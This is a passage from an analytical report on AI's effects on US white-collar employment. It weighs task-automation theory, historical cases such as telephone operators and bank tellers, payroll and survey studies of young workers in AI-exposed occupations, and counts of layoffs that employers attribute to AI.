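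If that is right, employment could hold steady through years of partial automation and then drop, so stable employment now would be weaker evidence against later job loss than it seems. Jobs with few tasks would also be most at risk. A data entry keyer does little besides data entry, while a management consultant, by Imas's count, has at least seven or eight distinct tasks.

Firms can also reorganise the work that remains after automation. If ten clerks are each left with a fifth of their old duties, the firm might keep all ten or give all the remaining work to two of them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects displacement to be more direct in clerical work than in law, medicine or management, where human judgement can remain the bottleneck.

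### Whether AI takes the expert or the routine part

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that employment and pay depend on which tasks a machine removes, as well as how many. If it removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and those who do can earn more. If it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

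Their main example is two American occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

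Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the reconciling and problem-solving. It took over the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them the counting and stocking.

Either case alone could have other explanations. Online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse work, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may simply have needed no more bookkeeping once it became cheap, which would be an elasticity below 1. Their stronger evidence is that the same pattern holds across 303 occupations. They scored the expertise in each task by how specialised the words in its description were, and found that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Compatible with this, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found in *The Remainder Effect* that employers asked for more skills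 in job advertisements after they automated.

An accounts payable clerk's easiest task is keying invoices, which is also the one AI does best. On this theory, firms would employ fewer clerks at higher pay, and the job would be harder to enter. But AI does not always automate the easiest tasks. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped novices most, and a tool like that makes a job easier to enter. Junior staff in law or finance do many of the tasks that senior colleagues find routine, so automating those tasks could cut entry-level jobs without reducing the profession's total pay.

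### Whether exposure is spread out or concentrated

Two jobs can have the same average exposure to AI even if AI affects every task in one and only a single task in the other. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which covered most of what operators did, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who can then do more research.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this with American data from 2010 to 2023. They used the résumés of employees who built AI systems to work out what each firm's AI did, and matched those uses to the tasks of its other staff. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the researchers used variation in something firms did not choose: the number of AI graduates from the universities where each firm usually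 recruited.

An occupation's share of its firm's jobs fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. The share rose by about 7.5% when that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss. The worst-hit occupations, in business, finance and engineering, lost nearly 2% of their share of employment over five years.

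This is the best direct evidence that AI can replace labour in particular tasks while total employment barely changes. But the data mostly predate generative AI and cover systems that firms built for specific purposes. A general office agent could affect nearly every task in a job at once, which would raise average exposure and leave workers less unaffected work to move to. Agents may therefore change total employment more than these earlier systems did.

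### Telephone operators and bank tellers

Dial telephones show what happens when a machine can do nearly all of a job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, then the main American telephone company, replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of the country's network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. Operator jobs had made up about 2% of employment among women that age.

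Later cohorts of young women were no less likely to have jobs. Many became typists and secretaries, mostly in industries that had not hired such workers before, and others went into lower-paid restaurant work. But ten years later, the operators who had lost their jobs were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more often in lower-paying occupations. Recovery was weaker where the Depression had reduced demand. This is mixed evidence on premise 5, whether other work absorbs displaced workers, because other jobs replaced the lost ones but the displaced operators were left worse off.

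Bank tellers are the usual counterexample to the claim that automating tasks reduces the number of jobs. Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015) reports that between 1985 and 2002 the number of US cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them (Fortune, 2026). Teller jobs grew by only 5%, while total US employment grew by about a quarter.

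Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which points to mobile apps and digital banking. The cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks, whereas the app gave customers less reason to visit a branch. In 2005, before this decline, automation would have looked harmless to tellers.

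### If AI can do the new tasks too

Those who predict mass job loss can accept all of this and reply that every earlier machine left people something else to do. When dial switching replaced telephone operators, young women who might have taken those jobs became typists instead. Amodei's "general labor substitute" would do the typing too. In the task model, new tasks help workers only if people have an advantage in them. If AI takes each new task as soon as it appears, I rises along with N, and labour's share shrinks towards zero.

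Some economists who study automation take the possibility seriously. In one of the two scenarios in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), machines make human expertise economically worthless. Autor and Thompson think AI differs from earlier machines because it learns from examples, so it can learn skills that nobody knows how to write down as rules. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation, where the number of human jobs and total labour income shrink at the same rate. Average pay in the remaining jobs may stay the same or rise, so high salaries for the remaining lawyers would not mean that lawyers as a group were safe.

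The argument is mostly sound if its assumption holds. But even if AI were better at everything, people could still find work if computing power were scarce enough that firms reserved it for the most valuable uses. That work might not pay well.

However, this assumption is very demanding. Across most office occupations, AI would have to do nearly all the tasks in a job to an acceptable standard, including the awkward ones that the others depend on. It would also have to master new tasks faster than people can. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* assumes both conditions in its most extreme scenario.

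Nobody has demonstrated this capability for whole jobs, and no model met the employee standard on even one task in Epoch's November trial. The capability may still arrive soon, since the best average score in that trial was 17 points higher than a month earlier. But neither the historical record nor the 2026 tests can confirm a forecast that relies on it.

There is even less evidence on new tasks. The Danish survey found that by 2024 AI had created some new work for people, including checking its output. Checking AI's code is one of the clearest examples, but by 2026 AI reviewers were doing much of it at the company that doubled its pull requests. People may keep doing other kinds of checking for longer, because few offices have anything like software's automatic tests.

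## Do employment figures show that AI is costing jobs?

If AI were already displacing office workers on a large scale, employment would be falling or unemployment rising in the occupations AI does best. US national totals show little sign of either. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, about the same as when Amodei made his forecast in May 2025. In November 2026, 6.9 million people were out of work, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official data.

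Hiring is weak, however. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. In any case, one month's figure is too unreliable to reveal an effect of AI. The Labor Department has revised its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000.

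### Comparing exposed workers with others

To separate AI's effect on employment from those of other economic changes, most researchers use difference-in-differences, as the freelance studies did. They subtract the change in employment among workers with little exposure to AI from the change among highly exposed workers.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of the subject, compares two groups of young workers. For every 100 workers each group had in November 2022, the exposed group had 89 by June 2026 and the other had 110. The exposed group lost 11 workers, but it was 21 short of the 110 it would have had if it had kept pace, a gap of 19%.

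The subtraction isolates AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which would not be true if something else, such as higher interest rates, hit the exposed occupations harder. It also exaggerates the loss when workers move from the exposed group to the other. If five young people who would have become programmers take warehouse jobs instead, the groups go from 100 each to 95 and 105. The exposed group is then almost 10% behind, although it has lost only 5% of its jobs and nobody is out of work.

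### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They tracked the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by the 2023 β ratings and split them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
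|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |

The top two rows show why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of economy-wide displacement. If the gap among the young had arisen because customers stopped buying software or insurance, experienced staff in those occupations should have suffered too, but the last row shows that their numbers grew about as fast as everyone else's. The gap among the young has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

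Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen because firms have hired fewer of them since 2022. Those who already had jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have young workers in other occupations. California may be an exception, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims there that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

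The best hint that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Claude. Employment of 22–25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose share of automated use was one standard deviation higher. Their employment did not grow more slowly in occupations with a higher share of augmentation, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. There is no obvious reason why high interest rates would affect occupations in this way.

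Even taken at face value, the gap is a small share of all jobs. The two most exposed groups held about 57% of the jobs held by people aged 22–25 in November 2022, so a 21-point shortfall in those groups is about 12% of the age group's jobs. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reports for ADP that employment across all ages was still 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed.

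### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The study's critics offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, and others pointed to over-hiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson answered, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

It is hard to separate the effects of interest rates and AI by timing alone, because rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation normally reacts to interest rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed groups stayed at 18 points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how rates affect office work. The gap also kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall,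 which is better evidence that rates aren't the cause.

Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, makes it only slightly smaller. The pandemic also distorted the starting point beyond technology. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30 points. Some of that fall is a return to normal, but the 13-point gain had gone by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took the exposed occupations well below where they were before the pandemic. Other researchers have found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, so a slower decline with an older cause could still explain part of the later fall.

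Remote work could matter because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the ADP data, and the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. Seniority is harder to judge from an online profile than age is from a payroll record, but neither study can show what caused the decline.

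Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, blames a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few new people. A general hiring freeze hurts people looking for a first job the most. It would hurt exposed occupations more if more of their beginners start after college, at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this seriously, but they found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree, where people start younger.

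### The adjustment for education

Adjusting for education is the only adjustment that substantially weakens the result. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and young people in occupations with many graduates have done badly whether or not AI affects those occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups in two samples, and the figures below show how far the most exposed group fell behind.

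| Firms in the sample | No adjustment | Adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| In the data since 2018 | 18 points | 9 points, barely significant |
| In the data since 2021 | 19 points | 6 points, not significant |

How to read the last column depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, or there are too many of them for the jobs available, the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so it may be part of the reason. If it is, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is closer to the truth.

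Data on occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees give some support to the AI explanation. Among these occupations, the most exposed have shrunk while the least exposed have grown, and the difference extends to workers up to age 30. Poor college teaching can't explain much of that. But in occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers has fallen by similar amounts at all levels of exposure. The range from 6 to 19 points is therefore a fair summary of what the payroll data allow, and even 19 points is not an estimate of AI's effect.

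### Other records of the same workers

ADP's customers are larger than the average employer, and the sample leaves out firms that opened after the sample period began. If jobs moved from old firms to small new ones, the payroll data would show the losses but not the gains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, with a margin of error that included zero. This serious discrepancy lies mostly in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations grew strongly in the survey but not in the ADP data. Part of it may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree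 closely, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. The survey therefore supports the finding in the industries Amodei's forecast covers, but not for the economy as a whole.

Government payroll records also show a decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI with the others. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22–24 fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. These data cover far more employers than ADP's do, but they identify industries, not occupations, so they can't separate a bank's junior analysts from its receptionists.

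Tucker found that the drop in hiring was immediate. The timing matches ChatGPT's release, but almost no firm had reorganised its work around a chatbot by early 2023. Firms could have held back on hiring in anticipation. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) tracks both hiring plans and AI deployment because employers may change their plans before they deploy any AI tools. Higher interest rates or the end of the technology boom would also have produced an immediate drop.

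Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found a similar fall, starting in 2022, in the hiring of young British workers in jobs exposed to AI. Interest rates also rose in Britain that year, so this finding does little to show whether AI or interest rates caused the fall. The Danish study found no sign up to the end of 2024 that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use employed fewer early-career staff.

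### Graduates in the summer of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a rise in unemployment once AI use at work had become much more common. They used the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22–25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than during the rest of the year, because so many of them start looking for work at once, so summer 2026 is best compared with earlier summers.

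Graduate unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four years. Nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one, a group the official rate excludes. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two points, but the increase in 2026 was still not statistically significant. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work, which is consistent with remote work as an alternative explanation to AI.

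This result conflicts less with the payroll data than it seems to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a gap of 15% by July 2025, so most of the decline had happened during the years that Fairlie and Wu use for comparison. Fairlie and Wu's study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026 but weak evidence about a decline under way since 2023.

A Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares graduates by subject. For those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying industries. Someone with a computing degree who takes a job in a shop earns less but is not unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu's measure would miss that loss. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the new research on college subjects strengthens the case that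 AI plays a role but does not rule out the cutback in technology hiring as a cause. That is sensible, because the most exposed subjects probably include computing, which would have suffered from both.

Most graduates still find the usual kinds of work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds that the occupations young graduates tend to enter have been growing. The share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen only slightly over the past three years. Figures for all graduates could easily hide a few bad years for programmers.

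### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic also used the household survey, but they sorted people by observed exposure. They compared the highest-scoring quarter of workers with the 30% who scored zero. They found that the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has grown only slightly since ChatGPT's release, and that the growth could be due to chance.

Massenkoff and McCrory then looked at hiring. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22–25 start a new job in an occupation with no observed exposure, and that rate has been stable. The rate at which they start jobs in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% on average compared with 2022. Workers over 25 show no such fall. This agrees with the payroll data in direction, but Massenkoff and McCrory describe the result as only just statistically significant. Some of the young people who did not start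 jobs in exposed occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to college. Survey respondents also sometimes misreport job changes.

According to Lichtenberg, McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate. He said that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened over the past year, and he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. An AI company has an interest in reporting that its product is not eliminating jobs. But the result contradicts the public warnings of the company's chief executive, and anyone can check at least part of it, because the unemployment data are public.

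The Budget Lab at Yale University and the think tank Brookings looked at the whole labour market instead, measuring how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that large-scale automation would leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk, but they found a broadly stable market. The Budget Lab's June 2026 update reached much the same conclusion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Neither the pace of change in the mix nor the time that people from highly exposed jobs spent unemployed had shifted noticeably, and the pattern resembled the one seen when computers and the internet arrived.

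This is strong evidence against mass displacement so far, but smaller effects might not show up. If the 1.2% of jobs missing from the ADP sample were missing nationally, and every young person affected had taken a job in another occupation, the mix of occupations would have changed by about one worker in a hundred. People move between growing and shrinking occupations all the time, so a change of that size would be hard to notice.

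### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimate of jobs lost comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report extends the growth in white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 to the present. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an Axios article, reports that the United States would now have about 33.4 million of these jobs on that path but has 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%.

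About 700,000 of the 1.5 million-job shortfall is a real decline in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have existed if growth had continued, so that figure depends entirely on the assumed trend. Fifteen years of past growth are a poor guide if the workforce is now growing more slowly because of retirements and tighter immigration policy.

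The researchers say that high interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may have contributed. If their trend line is right, the reversal can't fully explain the shortfall, because shedding the extra staff should have brought employment back to the line, not 1.5 million below it. Interest rates are harder to dismiss, because firms that find borrowing expensive may postpone projects that analysts and managers would have worked on.

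The report also finds that, in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when firms in some of the same industries were hiring unusually large numbers of beginners. The 1.5 million is therefore best read as an unexplained figure, with AI as one of several possible explanations.

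### Pay

Firms might respond to AI by paying people less instead of employing fewer of them. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, sorted by how much people use Claude for the tasks in each. They report that real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. They put the lost pay at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the 6.7% seems to be a gap in the level of pay rather than in its growth rate.

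The finding conflicts with the ADP data, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this difference was much smaller than the one in employment. Their data leave out bonuses and overtime, which could account for some of the disagreement. A change in the mix of workers could not explain it, because losing low-paid beginners would raise an occupation's average pay.

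Some of Edlich and Slok's detailed results are hard to believe. They estimate a 24.3% loss of pay for service workers and none for top earners. Most American firms were not using AI at all in 2025, so it is unlikely to have cut service workers' average pay by a quarter. Something else that happened to low-paid occupations after 2023 is a more likely cause. But Edlich and Slok's finding of no effect on employment fits the payroll data well, because they counted workers of all ages, and a 19% gap among people in their early twenties changes an occupation's total only slightly.

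### Why the studies can all be right

Much of the disagreement arises because the figures count different people. For example, there might be 100 new graduates whom employers would have hired into exposed occupations in 2022 but did not hire in 2026. Of these, 40 might take other jobs, 30 stay in education, 20 look for work and 10 want a job but not look for one.

| Measure | How many of the 100 it would show |
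|---|---|
| Payroll count of young people in exposed occupations | 100 |
| Official unemployment, plus those who want a job but are not looking | 30 |
| Official unemployment | 20 |
| Unemployment among people whose last job was in an exposed occupation | 0 |

The last row is zero because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, and new graduates usually haven't had one. A large decline in openings for beginners could therefore leave measured unemployment in exposed occupations unchanged. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge this problem, so they looked at hiring separately. The payroll count overstates the harm, because 40 of the 100 are working.

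Small effects are also hard to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the unexposed group's. The most exposed quarter of the labour force of about 172 million is about 43 million people, so one point is about 430,000. AI could have put several hundred thousand of them out of work without the method detecting it. The national job counts are no more precise. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it had overestimated employment by 818,000, though its preliminary correction for 2026 was only 79,000, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

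### How large a loss the figures rule out

The data rule out a white-collar recession in the United States up to the summer of 2026. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that their method would detect a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, from 3% to 6%, which would mean about 1.3 million more people out of work. National unemployment also doubled in the recession of 2007–09. If the most exposed tenth of all workers had lost their jobs, national unemployment would have risen from 4% to 13%. Unemployment of 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would be just as obvious.

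The data are much more compatible with large job losses from AI at entry level. If AI caused the whole 19% gap, it has already removed a substantial part of the openings that young people would have had in exposed occupations. The gap would have to reach about 50% to match Amodei's forecast for junior jobs. It grew by four points between July 2025 and June 2026, a pace that would bring it to 50% in 2033. To reach 50% by May 2030, it would have to widen almost twice as fast. If the true effect of AI is nearer the 6 points left after adjusting for education, matching the forecast would require a much sharper change.

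Some losses would not show up in any of these figures. ADP's sample leaves out freelancers, and the evidence that AI is displacing workers is strongest for freelance translators and writers. American statistics do not count call-centre staff in other countries who answer American customers. The newest payroll results in the main study are from June 2026, so they predate the models that came out in the autumn. Firms that cut graduate recruitment because of those models would mostly do so for people starting work in the summer of 2027.

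## Do layoffs blamed on AI show that AI replaced the workers?

Layoff announcements usually include a reason for the cuts, which payroll records do not. American employers have blamed AI for more than 200,000 planned job cuts since 2023, but that total is good evidence of AI's abilities only if the employers meant that AI had taken over the work.

### How the counts are made

The best-known count of job cuts blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives, which it does not verify. Its *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) lists AI as the stated reason for 101,743 of the 443,604 cuts (23%) announced in the first half of 2026.

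The widely repeated figure of more than 100,000 is therefore correct, though not everyone describes it correctly. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) that the figure covers only companies that blame AI in regulatory filings, but Challenger's report refers to announcements, which is a broader category.

The figures for each reason add up exactly to the total, so each job is counted under only one reason, even if the employer blames both AI and weak sales. A reorganisation around AI could plausibly be counted under "restructuring" (54,661 cuts) or "cost-cutting" (34,218) instead of AI. The number of cuts attributed to AI can therefore change by thousands depending on how a few large companies word their press releases.

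The count also covers planned job cuts, not completed layoffs. It includes some people who accept early retirement, and CME Group warns that it does not separate cuts scheduled for the short term from later ones.

The table shows how much the AI figure changes from month to month.

| Month | All announced cuts | Cuts that employers blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% |
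| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly count of layoffs blamed on AI fell 97% from its May record to its October low, though AI did not become less capable. The count mostly reflects when a few big employers announce their plans, so neither month's figure is much evidence of what AI can do.

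Procter & Gamble may explain most of the jump in November. The Ohio company announced that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 16,807 cuts for consumer products companies and 15,790 for Ohio, where employers had announced 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger put the Procter & Gamble cuts under AI, one company's four-year plan accounts for most of the month's AI total. Product supply also includes making and shipping goods, so many of these jobs are probably not white-collar.

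Insurance work is closer to the office work in the forecasts. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, in a separate count, found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, including about 1,200 in October. Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000. The totals are close, but this only shows that Goldman and Challenger found much the same announcements, since both accept the employer's stated reason for the layoffs.

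Both also leave out vacancies that a firm never advertises and teams that shrink as people quit. Goldman's modelling put AI's net drag on employment in the industries it affects at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Employers blamed AI for an average of 17,000 cuts a month in the first half of the year. Some of those cuts may not have happened yet, some may have had other causes, and AI may have created jobs that offset the rest. In August, Goldman's analysts described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

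### How the totals compare with ordinary layoffs

American employers lay off many people even in good years. The Labor Department's survey of employers counted roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in 2024. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 13,000 a month, which is less than 1% of the 2024 monthly figure. Even the record 38,579 in May was about 2%.

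Challenger's full count covers about 63,000 cuts a month, or roughly 4% of ordinary layoffs, since most employers don't announce theirs. AI's 21% share of announced cuts in 2026 can't be applied to layoffs in general, because large technology firms make many of the announcements and are more likely than a local builder or restaurant to mention AI.

The 214,218 job cuts blamed on AI since 2023 equal about 0.5% of the 40.7 million employees in management, business, legal and office support occupations. That would be a small loss even if AI had caused every cut and all of them had been in those occupations.

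Layoffs in general were also low in late 2026. *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level since the 1960s. Announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, but the end of DOGE, the federal government's cost-cutting drive, explains most of that fall, which weakens it as evidence of a calm job market. DOGE accounted for 293,753 cuts in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

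### Four things an "AI layoff" can mean

Suppose a company with ten accounts payable clerks lays off four of them and says the reason is AI. It could mean any of the following:

- **AI already does the work.** Software enters and checks the invoices, and six clerks can handle everything else.
- **The company expects AI to do the work.** It plans to install the software next year and cuts the jobs now.
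- **The company needs money for AI.** It is buying AI tools for its engineers and pays for them with the clerks' salaries. The six who are left work harder.
- **The company prefers AI as an explanation.** Sales have fallen, and investors would rather hear about new technology.

The company could issue the same press release in all four cases, but the layoffs are evidence of what AI can do now only if AI already does the work. If the company simply wanted to save money, the clerks' job losses aren't displacement by AI, because AI does not take over their tasks.

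Klarna and Salesforce both said that AI was already doing customer support work. Outside customer support, the closest example is the payments company Block. Fortune reported that Block cut 40% of its staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited "intelligence tools" and predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year. To keep output the same with 60% of the staff, each remaining employee would have to produce 67% more on average. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised software releases by 30% at most. Block may use AI better than most firms, but a cut this deep probably also reflects other factors, such as overstaffing or an expectation that better tools will arrive soon. Dorsey's prediction also looks doubtful so far, since employers announced fewer job cuts from January through November 2026 than in the same months of any year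 since 2023.

Procter & Gamble is the clearest example of a company acting on expectations, since its target date is 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the layoffs, said companies citing AI in November were tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". Such a plan can be sensible, because a company that intends to automate over four years has to decide early which jobs to refill, but it is a projection that the company can drop if the technology disappoints.

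Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, seems to fit the third meaning, in which a company needs money for AI. Konduparty, citing Reuters, reports that Intuit cut 17% of its workforce while increasing its focus on AI. That does not prove that the savings paid for AI, but Andy Challenger thinks this happens often. He said in April that "the money for those roles" is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs. Technology firms have the largest AI budgets and announced the most job cuts, 178,450 of the 692,510 in the first eleven months of 2026.

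Companies have no incentive to admit using AI as a cover story for layoffs, so the evidence that they do is indirect. Salesforce's chief executive attributes job cuts to AI, but the company's official filings do not link the cuts to AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that when a company can't name the work its AI plan will change, the plan looks a lot like cost-cutting. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that she did not see AI replacing workers en masse in the data.

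Some employers may instead have a motive to hide AI's role, since blaming it can upset staff and customers. A firm that has automated a department might call the layoffs restructuring. Counts of layoffs blamed on AI could therefore understate or overstate how many workers it replaced, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

The timing of layoffs is also a poor guide to what AI can do. Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If that holds for AI, a firm might already be able to do without some of its staff but keep them until the next recession, so the low counts of late 2026 are weak evidence that AI cannot replace people.

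### What executives expected and what happened

In surveys, executives often expect job cuts that don't happen. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 global survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Even so, the share expecting cuts over the next year rose to 39%. If results fall short of expectations by the same proportion as before, about 17% will make cuts.

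The two rounds may not have reached the same people, so the comparison is approximate. It also doesn't show whether the 14% cut jobs because AI was doing the work or because they thought it soon would. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues doesn't show this either, but there too, executives expected job cuts that few had yet seen.

These results make it plausible that many of the announced layoffs were based on what managers expect AI to do, rather than on what it can do now.

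### What workers report

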